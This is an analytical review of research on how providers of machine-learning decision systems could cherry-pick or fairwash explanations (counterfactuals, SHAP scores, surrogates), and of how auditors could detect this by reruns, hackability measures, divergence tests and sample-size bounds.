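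A provider can also leave out candidates. Hinns and colleagues list seeds, settings, starting points and computing budgets among the things it may have explored but not disclosed. In the extreme case, the stated specification has one model, one method and one seed, so it has exactly one admissible explanation, which ranks first under every utility function. The auditor can confirm by rerunning it that the explanation is reproducible, but the ranking rule has no effect on which explanation is chosen.

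A provider's freedom to cherry-pick depends on the specification. Hinns and colleagues argue that omittance is easier when many choices would look reasonable and many candidates tie or nearly tie. If a field had only one accepted method and one accepted rule, a provider could hardly replace either without an auditor noticing the change in its explanations.

### Why a provider would select

Bob wants to hide discrimination by creating a false impression that the model is fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Goethals and colleagues say researchers have studied this motive more than any other. Fairwashing harms people who were unfairly refused, because they never learn that they could contest the decision.

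Besides fairwashing, an organization could avoid liability by shifting blame. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could report the explanation that points to human error and leave out the one pointing to the car's design. A hospital or a manufacturer of surgical equipment could do the same after a failed operation. Goethals and colleagues warn that dangerous flaws could then go unnoticed and harm later users.

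Some providers may want to use explanations to promote their beliefs. Goethals and colleagues imagine an organisation that favours stricter immigration rules and has a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. The model uses employment, language skills, government support and community involvement, but the organisation publishes explanations that stress only the first two. Many people would take these explanations as facts about integration, although they describe only part of how a model makes its predictions.

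A provider's beliefs can also lead it to treat individuals differently. It might give the applicants it prefers short, practical explanations, but tell older people or people with health problems that they need a far higher income or a different age. The model itself may treat both groups alike, with the discrimination entirely in the explanations.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) examines how providers could also make money from explanations by showing advertisements alongside them. A rejected job applicant might learn that listing Python on their CV would have led to an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course. The provider would then have a reason to choose whichever explanation attracts the advertisement that pays the most.

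Other providers could profit more directly. A hospital might favour explanations that point to expensive treatments, and an insurer might favour explanations that point to cheap ones. A lender could explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. Goethals and colleagues add that an online platform could give each user the explanation that best fits the user's existing views, to keep users on the site.

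A provider might also have unselfish motives, such as avoiding explanations that reinforce stereotypes, although Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should have the power to decide this. In all these scenarios the explanations remain factually correct, and cherry-picking them may well be legal.

The provider's motive affects what an auditor should compare. If a provider sends poor explanations to applicants it does not want, quality scores may well show it, because that group will receive explanations that require larger changes. Researchers already use the size of these changes, called distance, to assess whether people have a fair chance to reverse a decision. But a biased model would create the same gap, since the people it disadvantages need larger changes to get a different decision. The auditor would therefore have to compare the reported distances with the shortest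 ones available to each group.

A provider can hide a sensitive feature without sending anyone a poor explanation. Hinns and colleagues tested only this kind of concealment, so their results on quality scores are weak evidence about the other motives for cherry-picking.

### Rerunning the stated rule

The tests used Adult, a public data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was a random forest, and the explanations came from the random version of DiCE. This algorithm replaces a randomly chosen feature with another person's value from the training data. If single replacements do not change the prediction, it replaces two features at a time, then three, and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

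In the first test, Alice is an auditor who asks Bob for his full procedure and for his explanations of the first ten people in the test data. Bob uses one model with a fixed seed and runs DiCE with ten seeds, so each person has up to ten candidate explanations. He says he reports the closest one, but he avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status.

Alice generates all the candidates and finds that Bob did not always report the closest, so his explanations are further away on average than the best candidates. With fixed seeds, a single mismatch is enough to show this without statistics, because Alice can point to a candidate that Bob's procedure produced and that ranks higher under his own rule than the one he reported.

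To find out why the mismatches occurred, she could look at what the better candidates have in common. If each one changed sex, relationship or marital status, outdated software would be an unlikely cause. She would then know what to ask Bob, though the pattern would not prove what he intended.

In the second test, Bob avoids the same features but says he reports the explanation that changes the fewest features. For the first ten people, each of his explanations changes as few features as the best candidate, so Alice finds nothing. When she checks the first 100 people, eight of his explanations change more features than necessary.

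Sparsity was a weaker test than proximity because it produces many ties. If several candidates each change one feature, Bob can report one that avoids the three sensitive features without making the explanation longer. The eight mismatches are therefore only the cases in which avoiding those features made an explanation longer. In other cases, he may have replaced an explanation with another of the same length.

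By the definition, such a replacement is also cherry-picking if the tie-break favours the other explanation. Hinns and colleagues assume in this setting that the provider has disclosed its tie-break, but they report comparing utilities. Suppose the tie-break is to report the candidate with the lowest seed number. Seed 1 gives an explanation that changes marital status, and seed 4 gives one that changes working hours. Bob reports the second. Both change one feature, so comparing their utilities would not reveal the replacement. Comparing the explanations themselves would show that Bob should have reported the first. Alice might have found mismatches even among the first ten people if she had checked the whole ranking.

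### How many cases to check

Suppose a rerun would find a mismatch in a share $q$ of all cases. If Alice draws $n$ of them at random from a large number, the chance that she finds none is $(1-q)^n$. At a rate of 8%, ten cases miss the selection about 43% of the time, since $0.92^{10}\approx 0.43$. To reduce this to 5%, she needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.92}\ \approx\ 35.9,$$

or 36 cases. The number rises quickly when mismatches are rarer:

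| Share of cases with a mismatch | Chance that ten cases show none | Cases needed to find one with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 8% | 43% | 36 |
| 15% | 20% | 19 |
| 25% | 6% | 11 |

The 8% is an estimate from 100 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 15%. An auditor who wanted to allow for a rate as low as 3.5% would need about 85 cases.

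The same calculation shows that a clean result from a small audit is weak evidence of a low mismatch rate. If ten random cases show no mismatch, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 26%. With 100 clean cases, the limit falls to about 3%.

An auditor needs fewer cases when sampling from a small batch. If five out of 500 explanations break the rule, a random sample of 225 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. In a very large population with the same 1% rate, the auditor would need 299. This is a standard calculation in auditing, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has published tables of the chance of finding at least one error in populations of 500 and 600.

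These figures assume that the auditor draws the cases at random and that the provider does not know in advance which ones the auditor will check. Alice's audit does not meet these conditions well, because she asked for the first ten people in a test set. An auditor of a real lender should draw from the explanations the lender has already sent to applicants.

### Average scores over 200 runs

An auditor needs a procedure's seeds to rerun it exactly. Without them, the auditor might still hope to detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations, because a provider that passes over its best explanations should report worse ones on average.

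Hinns and colleagues tested this by running DiCE in two settings, one where it could change any feature and one where it could change only features that were not sensitive. They ran each setting with 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the search, and averaged the number of changed features over the same 500 people each time. This gave 100 pairs of runs that differed only in the restriction. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run, which could never mention a sensitive feature, scored better because it changed fewer features on average.

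This could not happen if DiCE always found the shortest explanation. The restricted search chooses from a subset $E'$ of the explanations $E$ that the full search could return, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole set:

$$\max_{e\in E'}u(x,e)\ \le\ \max_{e\in E}u(x,e).$$

But DiCE reports the first change that works, and removing some features can steer its random search away from changes that contribute little. Hinns and colleagues add that a smaller space is easier to search with a fixed amount of compute, so a provider that excludes gender may even report explanations with higher scores.

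The 100 pairs contain some evidence of the restriction. If the restriction made no difference, the restricted run should win about half of them, and the chance of it winning 25 or fewer would be less than one in a million if the pairs were independent. They are only roughly independent, because all the runs explain the same 500 people.

In their abstract, Hinns and colleagues nevertheless call cherry-picked explanations statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. This is too strong for the two sets of runs as a whole, but it fairly describes the auditor's position. Someone who had both runs from a pair could guess that the one with more changes was restricted and be right about three times in four. An auditor has only the provider's run and any unrestricted runs she produces herself, and a restricted run's average will often fall among their averages.

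Averages also dilute the effect of selection. If eight in 100 explanations each change one feature too many, the average rises by only 0.08 features, a difference that a change of random seed could easily explain. A case-by-case check of 500 people would find 40 mismatches, each proof of a breach.

Proximity and plausibility detected selection no better. With 50 seeds in each group, the scores of restricted runs fell well within the range of unrestricted ones, often near its centre. The auditor's task is even harder if she does not know which score the provider was trying to maximise, because explanations that require large changes might come from selection or from an honest procedure that puts plausibility first.

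Changing the search seed affected sparsity more than changing the model seed did, and switching between versions of DiCE affected proximity and plausibility more than changing seeds within the random version did. Fixing the seeds is therefore not enough to prevent selection, since a provider could still choose among several methods after seeing their results, even if all of them are deterministic.

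These experiments used one data set, one type of model and one family of algorithms. The random version of DiCE also does little to search for the best explanation, which adds to the variation. If an algorithm always found the best explanation, selection could only lower its scores, so quality scores might detect selection better. With a rule as coarse as sparsity, though, the drop could still be very small.

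### What a rerun cannot find

Hinns and colleagues found that average quality scores failed to reveal the selection, but that rerunning the procedure revealed it within ten cases under proximity and within 100 under sparsity. Their conclusion that detection is extremely limited in practice combines these rather different results. An auditor who can obtain the model, methods, seeds and a rule with few ties has a good test of conformance, and can decide in advance how many cases to check.

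Even this test cannot reveal omittance. If Bob had disclosed that he excluded the three sensitive features, but not that he decided to do so after seeing the explanations, the mismatch rate $q$ would be zero and no sample, however large, would reveal the timing. The exclusion would still be on file, so an auditor could ask whether it was sound.

A rule that looks neutral but favours the same explanations is harder to question. For a single applicant, a provider can easily find such a rule after choosing the explanation, as the lender did with proximity. But the rule it discloses has to fit every case the auditor checks. Each additional case makes such a rule harder to find, although Hinns and colleagues point out that no finite audit can exclude this possibility. They recommend that auditors also test how the explanations change when they vary the seed and other parts of the specification.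 Overall, they prefer standards set in advance to metrics applied afterwards.

An auditor who can run the model can also examine which features the explanations mention, which proximity, plausibility and sparsity scores do not measure. *Monetizing Explainable AI* notes that counterfactuals could have revealed discrimination in hiring if gender, or keywords related to women, had often appeared in them. The auditor could generate explanations with no features excluded, count how many mention a sensitive feature, and compare this with the provider's explanations. If 5% of the auditor's explanations mention marital status, the chance that none of 100 honestly produced explanations mentions it is about 0.6%, since $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$.

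The auditor should count one of her own explanations only if it needs the change in marital status, which she can check by undoing that change and seeing whether the decision reverts. The provider's explanations could mention marital status less often than hers for an innocent reason, such as a published rule that explanations may mention only things an applicant can change. But the cases she counted still show directly that the model's decisions depend on marital status.

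## How much can the choice of model or surrogate change an explanation?

By rerunning a provider's procedure, an auditor can check how the provider chose among explanations of the models on file, but not how it chose those models. A provider could train several equally accurate models, compare their explanations, and keep the model whose explanations it likes best. Its reports would still describe that model accurately and rank first under the stated rule.

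The lender described earlier has two equally accurate models, one based only on salary and the other only on area. Salary and area match for nine in ten of its applicants. Under the area model, applicants from affluent areas have a 0.8 chance of approval and those from poor areas have a 0.2 chance. Under the salary model, the chances are 0.74 and 0.26. Switching to the salary model removes area from the explanations but narrows the approval gap between the areas only from 60 to 48 percentage points.

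An explanation that lists only salary is true of the salary model. But the lender would mislead a regulator by citing it as evidence that area does not help predict repayment, or that people from poor areas do as well as everyone else.

### Selecting among equally accurate models

In *X-Hacking* (2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues named this practice after p-hacking. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, showed that analysts can often find a model at least as accurate as a standard one and with SHAP scores that support a conclusion they chose in advance. The study presents no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. According to the conference summary, inexperienced or hurried analysts can also do it by accident.

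Of 92 leading features in 23 data sets, 20 kept their importance in every sufficiently accurate model the search found. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between these 20 and the rest to redundancy, since a model can replace a feature only if other features carry the same information. They conclude that if all features are independent, nobody can change the SHAP scores without changing the model's accuracy.

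This is a useful guide, but not strictly true. Suppose that income and savings are independent and each is high for half of all borrowers. Borrowers with both high always repay, borrowers with both low never do, and half of the rest repay. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only savings are each right 75% of the time, and no model can do better. A lender could therefore choose which of two independent features appears in its explanations, although the two models would disagree about half of the applicants.

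An auditor with the raw data can see how much a provider's choice of model could have changed an explanation by training many plausible models and plotting a feature's importance in each one. Sharma and colleagues suggest checking where the provider's reported value falls on this plot. For example, if area ranks among the top three features in 194 of 200 models, an explanation from one of the other six is unusual.

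An unusual explanation is only weak evidence that the provider selected it. An honest provider's value falls in the most extreme 5% of the plot one time in twenty, so an auditor who checks 20 unrelated features of an honest provider's model has a 64% chance of finding at least one such value. A provider who selected a model from the middle of the plot would not stand out. The plot also depends on which models the auditor considers plausible.

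### Explanation hackability

Many organisations build models with automated machine-learning tools, which train a range of models and return the most accurate one. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two of these tools, AutoGluon and H2O, by how much explanations vary among each tool's near-best models. They call this measure explanation hackability.

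The calculation starts with the Rashomon set $R$, which here contains every model whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. For each feature $j$, it takes the overlap between $R$ and the models that rank $j$ among their $k$ most important features. With $r_h(j)$ for the rank of feature $j$ in model $h$, the share of near-best models in that overlap is

$$s_j=\frac{|\{h\in R : r_h(j)\le k\}|}{|R|},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{hackability}=1-\max_j s_j.$$

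Hackability is zero if all the near-best models share at least one top feature, and 0.6 if the most common top feature is shared by only 40% of them.

Suppose two lenders each have ten near-best models, and we count how many of these rank each feature in their top two:

| | Income | Debt | Area | Age | Hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lender | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |

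All ten of the first lender's models have income in the top two, but the lender can still choose between five that also feature area and five that do not. This is a counterexample to the claim by Woźnica and colleagues that at a score of zero no manipulation is possible without a loss of performance. A lender that wants to keep area out of its explanations has as much choice in the first case as in the second. An auditor who is worried about a particular feature should look at that feature's own share $s_j$. If the share is strictly between 0 and 1, the provider could choose among these models whether the feature made the top $k$, but if it is 0 or 1, the provider had no such choice.

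The score is also hard to compare across data sets because its upper limit depends on the number of features, $d$. Each model has exactly $k$ features in its top $k$, so the shares add up to $k$ and the largest is at least $k/d$. Hackability therefore cannot exceed $1-k/d$. With $k=3$, the limit is 0.4 for five features and 0.98 for 171, the smallest and largest feature counts listed in the benchmark.

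The benchmark used 28 data sets, each with two possible outcomes. On most of them, AutoGluon's hackability was close to zero at small tolerances, so its near-best models shared at least one top feature. H2O's scores were clearly higher and varied more between data sets. Both tools' scores rose as the tolerance grew, and the gap remained. H2O's near-best models also gave different predictions for the same case more often.

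Woźnica and colleagues conclude that people who use H2O are considerably more exposed to X-hacking than people who use AutoGluon. They acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. They capped H2O at 20 models because it ran out of memory, and they measured importance differently for the two tools. The cap probably does not explain H2O's higher scores, because a few models are more likely than many to share a top feature by chance. The difference in measurement is more serious. For AutoGluon and most H2O models, they shuffled each feature's values and recorded how much performance fell, but for H2O's neural networks they took importance scores from the internal weights. These networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at a tolerance of 1% and 29.9% at 15%, so part of the rise in H2O's hackability with tolerance may come from mixing two measures.

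The tolerances ranged from 1% to 25% of the best score, and a model 25% worse than the best is hardly an equally good alternative. The results at 1% are the most relevant to an auditor, because a provider could easily defend a loss that small.

A provider could also justify using either tool. The table shows the best model from each tool on four credit data sets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.

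| Data set | Accuracy, AutoGluon | Accuracy, H2O | AUC, AutoGluon | AUC, H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.814 |
| Home equity credit | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Credit card default | 0.824 | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.854 |

AutoGluon is more accurate on all four, but H2O has the higher AUC on the first two. Over all 28 data sets, H2O's best models found 74% of the positive cases on average, compared with 56% for AutoGluon's. A provider that had tried both tools could justify the model it wanted by citing the measure on which that model did better. The explanation specification should therefore name the tool, the performance measure and the tolerance as well as the final model. Hackability shows how much freedom these choices give a provider, but it cannot show that the provider used that freedom.

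### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A provider that explains its decisions with a surrogate model also chooses the surrogate. Because the surrogate does not make the decisions, the provider can change the explanation without changing how it treats anyone. In this setting, fairwashing means presenting a surrogate that is fairer than the model it is supposed to describe. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that surrogates less than half as unfair as the original model could still match at least 81% to 96% of its decisions, depending on the data set, so high fidelity does not rule out fairwashing.

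They also proposed measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. Like hackability, a wide range shows that there is room to choose a surrogate selectively. To judge the surrogate it received, an auditor needs to know where that surrogate disagrees with the model.

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a test for this. A group of people who suspect discrimination give the auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor runs the surrogate on the same data. For each group $a$, such as women or men, the auditor calculates two rates:

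$$T_a=\Pr[\text{surrogate approves}\mid\text{model approved},a],\qquad F_a=\Pr[\text{surrogate approves}\mid\text{model refused},a].$$

These rates and their complements form the list $C_a=[T_a,\,F_a,\,1-F_a,\,1-T_a]$. The test statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, applied to the lists for the two groups:

$$D=\sum_{r=1}^{4} C_{0,r}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,r}}{C_{1,r}}.$$

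If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the surrogate.

Suppose a lender's model approves 40% of women and 60% of men, and compare two surrogates for it:

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, of women the model approved | 90% | 95% |
| Approves, of women the model refused | 10% | 20% |
| Approves, of men the model approved | 90% | 80% |
| Approves, of men the model refused | 10% | 5% |
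| Approval rate, women and men | 42% and 58% | 50% and 50% |
| Agreement with the model, women and men | 90% and 90% | 86% and 86% |
| Divergence $D$ | 0 | 0.23 |

The second surrogate hides the whole gap but loses only four points of fidelity. Comparing fidelity between groups would not expose the problem. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures fidelity gaps in two ways, as the largest deviation of any group from the average and as the mean difference between groups, and both would be zero here. The divergence reveals the difference because it separates the two kinds of error. This surrogate errs in women's favour and against men, and these errors cancel out in the overall figures.

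### Why honest surrogates differ from the model

The honest surrogate also looks fairer than the model, since its gap is 16 points and the model's is 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this happens even when a surrogate makes the same errors in both groups. If $\Delta_B$ is the model's gap and $\Delta_I$ the surrogate's, and both groups have the same rates $T$ and $F$, then

$$\Delta_B-\Delta_I=\Delta_B\,(1+F-T).$$

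In the example, this is $0.20\times(1+0.1-0.9)=0.04$. Random errors push the two groups' approval rates closer together, and the effect disappears only if the surrogate is perfect or the model has no gap. Finding that a surrogate is somewhat fairer than the model is therefore not evidence of intent.

Surrogates built without any intent to mislead also often match the model better for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that fidelity, measured by accuracy, differed between protected groups by 0.3% to 20.6%. One possible reason is that a surrogate trained mostly on one group's records fits the other group less well.

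Small samples also produce some divergence. If the true rates are equal and the auditor has $n$ people in each of the four categories (women and men whom the model approved or refused), the expected value of $D$ is roughly $2/n$, or about 0.1 with 20 people in each category and 0.01 with 200. A handful of complaints is therefore too few to apply a strict threshold to $D$.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on three data sets, with four types of complex model and two types of surrogate. The more the surrogates understated the gap, the larger the divergence was. For a random forest trained on data about criminal defendants and explained by a decision tree, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence. In some cases, the honest and fairwashed surrogates differed by more than 0.6.

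They also tested whether a provider that knew about the detector could evade it. One model of the same defendants had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. Even the stricter threshold therefore let a provider hide half of the gap, although they describe the detector as robust. A still lower threshold would let a provider hide less, but it would need more data and flag more honestly built surrogates.

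A large divergence is good evidence that a surrogate is unsound for a question about fairness, because the surrogate describes the model differently for the two groups. The divergence alone doesn't show whether the provider did this on purpose. To investigate this, the auditor could ask for the training procedure and check whether an ordinary surrogate, fitted to the same data only for fidelity, has a similar divergence.

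### When the provider controls the auditor's data

The detector depends on decisions that people actually received. A later paper, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023), considers an auditor who can only query an interface that the provider runs. It proves that this auditor cannot detect a provider that shows a fair model on the interface and uses an unfair one for real decisions, because the auditor's queries never reach the unfair model.

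They recommend comparing the interface with a second source that the provider does not control, such as what ordinary users see. The sources need not match perfectly, but the auditor must know how often they would disagree if the provider were honest. In their experiment, the auditor inferred gender from names and was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest provider would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. A provider that had altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19. With a total budget of 750 queries, including the 127 comparisons, the audit detected manipulation 70% of the time.

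The audit judges separately whether the system is unfair and whether the interface misrepresents it. A finding of misrepresentation is direct evidence that the provider substituted something, which neither hackability nor the surrogate test can supply. But the finding holds only if the auditor estimated the error rate independently, because a provider that supplied the figure could pass off its own changes as ordinary noise.

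### Testing whether the named features predict the decision

Feature attributions can also hide a protected attribute. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a method for evaluating feature attributions without a known correct explanation. AXE tests whether the features marked as important in an explanation are enough to predict the model's decision.

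For each applicant, AXE takes the $n$ features with the largest scores in the explanation. It finds the $k$ people in the data who are most similar on those features, and uses the model's decisions for them to predict its decision for the applicant. The AXE score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is right. If a model approves everyone with a high salary and nobody else, an explanation that names salary scores 1. In the lender's data, an explanation that names area scores about 0.9, because area predicts salary nine times in ten.

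Scores for a single applicant can be coarse. Rawal and colleagues scored four explanations of the same diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. They conclude that SHAP was the most useful, but its lead over integrated gradients amounts to one neighbour.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) also reports the experiment behind the claim that AXE detects fairwashing 100% of the time. The experiment used ten models across three data sets, one on credit and two on criminal justice. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, sex or race, but led SHAP or LIME to name an irrelevant feature. The researchers wrote explanations by hand that each named a single feature, and checked whether AXE gave the highest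 score to the one that named the protected attribute. It did so for all ten models, scoring the correct explanations 0.955 to 1.000 and the misleading ones 0.680 to 0.765. Of two older measures, which change a feature and record how much the output changes, one succeeded for seven of the ten models and the other for three.

This is a good result, but the test included no honest explanations that AXE could have wrongly flagged, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, even if we treat the cases as independent. The auditor also has to compare candidates, because someone who received only the misleading explanation, with a score of 0.74, would not know that a better one existed without also testing the protected attribute.

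The models were also unusually easy to explain because each relied on one feature, which therefore predicted its decisions almost perfectly. Suppose instead that a model approves applicants for whom at least two of income, savings and job security are high, and that these features are independent and each high for half of the applicants. Each feature alone predicts the decision 75% of the time. Suppose the data also include a credit rating that the model does not use but that matches its decisions 90% of the time. With $n=1$, AXE gives a higher score to an explanation that lists the rating than to one that lists any feature the model uses. With $n=3$, the correct explanation scores 1, so an auditor should try several values of $n$, as Rawal and colleagues suggest.

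They also write that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. But like conditional SHAP scores, it can show only that those attributes help predict the model's decisions. If ethnic group replaced the credit rating, AXE would favour an explanation that named ethnic group, even though the model did not use it.

This follows from Rawal and colleagues' view that an evaluation should depend only on how a model treats realistic cases. AXE therefore never tests the model on artificial records, which protects it against models that behave differently on them. But this also means AXE cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together, which an auditor could do by editing one of them and running the model again.

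*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such choices can reverse a verdict. Two common criteria are sufficiency, which measures how well the named features alone preserve the model's score, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls without them. Suppose an approved applicant with high income, large savings and some debt has a score of 0.9. The score is 0.9 on income alone and 0.7 on savings alone. It falls to 0.6 without income and to 0.3 without savings. An explanation that names income therefore does better on sufficiency, while one that names savings does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that auditors must justify their choice of criterion by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

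A low AXE score is therefore evidence that an explanation is unsound for someone who wants to predict the model's decisions, but it does not show why the provider reported that explanation. A high score does not rule out selection either, because AXE examines one model at a time. If the lender had trained both the salary model and the area model and kept the salary model because of its explanations, an explanation that named salary would still get a perfect score. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established faithfulness measures often share this limitation.

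## How many queries does it take to check explanations from outside?

Most of the checks so far require material from the provider, such as its models, seeds or training data. Providers often keep these secret, so an outside auditor may have only the explanations, the decisions and explanations given to a sample of people, or an interface she can query.

### Explanations alone

Suppose refused applicants pool the counterfactuals they received, and the lender discloses nothing else. Hinns and colleagues prove that these applicants cannot tell whether an explanation is cherry-picked if the models, methods and utility function are all unrestricted. Any conceivable explanation could come from some model and method, so every explanation is admissible. To clear the lender, the applicants would have to show that no admissible explanation ranks higher than what it sent.

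The lender could even claim that its specification admits only one explanation. Nothing in the letters could contradict this, so an honest lender and a dishonest one can send identical letters.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible explanations is finite in practice, and Hinns and colleagues accept that detecting cherry-picking is logically possible. Finding one better candidate explanation proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate. Ten fields with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$ possible records.

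Applicants can still compare some facts in their letters. Each counterfactual implies two decisions, a refusal for the original record and an approval for the altered one. If the lender refused someone whose record exactly matches the altered one, either the letter is false or the lender used more than one model. Such matches will be rare when the form has many fields.

### When the provider declares a simple model

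Applicants can check more if the lender says what kind of model it uses. Retail banks, for example, have long used linear scorecards, although the law does not require them to. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a model uses only income and a gender code of 0 or 1. It applies an exclusive-or rule, approving an applicant if either the gender code is 1 or the income is above 50,000, but not both.

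Two letters are enough to show that this model is not linear. One applicant has gender code 0 and an income of 40,000, and learns that 60,000 would have led to approval. Another has gender code 1 and an income of 60,000, and learns that 40,000 would have. A linear model approves when the score

$$w_1\cdot\text{income}+w_2\cdot\text{gender}+b$$

is positive. The letter to the first applicant requires $w_1$ to be positive, and the letter to the other requires it to be negative.

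Hinns and colleagues state the general result using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no decisions. For linear models with two features, it is 3. They argue that if the reported explanations imply behaviour that needs a higher VC dimension than the declared class has, the explanations cannot all come from that class.

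But the VC dimension is a property of a class of models, not of a pattern of decisions. A class that contains only the exclusive-or rule produces the exclusive-or pattern and has a VC dimension of zero. Three points can also be enough to rule out a linear model. If, among people of the same gender, a lender refuses those with incomes of 40,000 and 80,000 but approves those with incomes of 60,000, no linear model fits, even though the number of points does not exceed the VC dimension.

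A sharper test is whether any model in the declared class $F$ fits every reported point. With $y_i$ for the decision on record $x_i$, the question is whether

$$\exists f\in F:\quad f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

For linear models, standard optimisation software can answer this quickly, even for thousands of points.

The auditor also needs to know what the lender means by "linear". Many scorecards give points for income bands, and such a scorecard could approve only applicants in the middle band. But it could not produce the exclusive-or pattern, because it adds the points for income to the points for gender, so a higher income cannot raise the total for one gender and lower it for another.

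If no model fits, the letters and the declaration cannot both be right. Hinns and colleagues take this as a sign of omittance, though a lender that retrained its model between letters could produce the same mismatch. The test also misses ordinary cherry-picking. Every letter would fit if Bob had a linear model that penalised women but sent only the explanations about income and years worked.

### Decisions and explanations for a random sample

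In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who has the model's decisions and explanations for $n$ people drawn at random from the population. She cannot test the model on applicants she makes up. A campaign group that collects letters from a lender's customers would be in roughly this position, although volunteers are rarely a random sample.

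They define a local explanation for a person $x$ as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$. $R_x$ is a region of similar people that includes $x$, and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should imitate the model $f$ within that region. Anchors, a method that explains decisions with if-then rules, fits this definition well. If its rule is that the lender refuses people who earn €20,000 to €25,000 and have worked less than two years, the region is everyone who meets both conditions, and $g_x$ refuses them all. LIME and gradient-based methods fit less neatly, because they imply a linear classifier near $x$ but do not specify how far from $x$ it applies. SHAP does not fit at all, because it is unclear what its region or classifier would be.

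The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple classifier is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\,[\,g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\,].$$

If the lender approved 10% of the people covered by the rule above, the local loss would be 0.1. The auditor then chooses a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations reach it:

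$$L_\gamma=\Pr\,[\,L(x)\ge\gamma\,].$$

A plain average would not distinguish a provider whose explanations are all slightly wrong from one that gives a few people completely false ones.

A low loss means little if the regions are tiny, because an explanation that covers only the applicant is never wrong but merely repeats the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure locality, $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region.

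### Why small regions require large samples

To measure a local loss, the auditor needs other people from the same region. Suppose two lenders send explanations that always predict approval, and an explanation counts as bad if the lender refuses at least 15% of the people in the region it covers. One lender refuses nobody in half of the regions and 20% of people in the rest, so half of its explanations are bad. The other refuses 10% in every region, so none of its explanations are bad.

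If the sample contains at most one person from each region, both lenders refuse 10% of the people in it, and the auditor cannot tell the lenders apart. She needs regions with at least two people in the sample. The uneven lender refuses both members of a pair from the same region 2% of the time, and the even lender 1%.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove their lower bound by extending this idea. They construct longer lists of refusal rates that look exactly alike until the auditor has many people from one region. Their theorem allows two kinds of tolerance. The auditor may misjudge explanations whose local loss is within a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of the threshold, and her final estimate may be off by $\epsilon_2$. If $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two, then for every auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which she fails at least a third of the time whenever

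$$n\ \le\ \frac{1}{2592\,\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}.$$

They also describe an auditor that succeeds with enough data. It splits the sample in two, uses one part to measure the local losses of the explanations in the other, and reports the share above the threshold. Ignoring logarithms, it needs about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

people. In both bounds, the number grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

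If the smallest region holds one person in a million, the threshold is 10%, and both tolerances are 0.01, the lower bound is about 12,800 people. Its constant is conservative, and inserting these numbers directly into the proof raises the bound to about a million. For 95% confidence, the full formula for the successful auditor gives about 180 trillion. Most of this gap comes from the strict tolerance, since the auditor must measure each local loss to within a tenth of a percentage point.

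The task is much easier with larger regions and looser tolerances. Suppose every region covers at least 1% of people and the threshold is 20%. The auditor must count explanations with a local loss above 30% as bad and those below 10% as acceptable, but may classify the rest either way. Her final estimate may be off by up to ten percentage points. The formula then gives a sample of about 870,000 people, but the procedure needs only 523 people in each region, so just under 100,000 would probably be enough.

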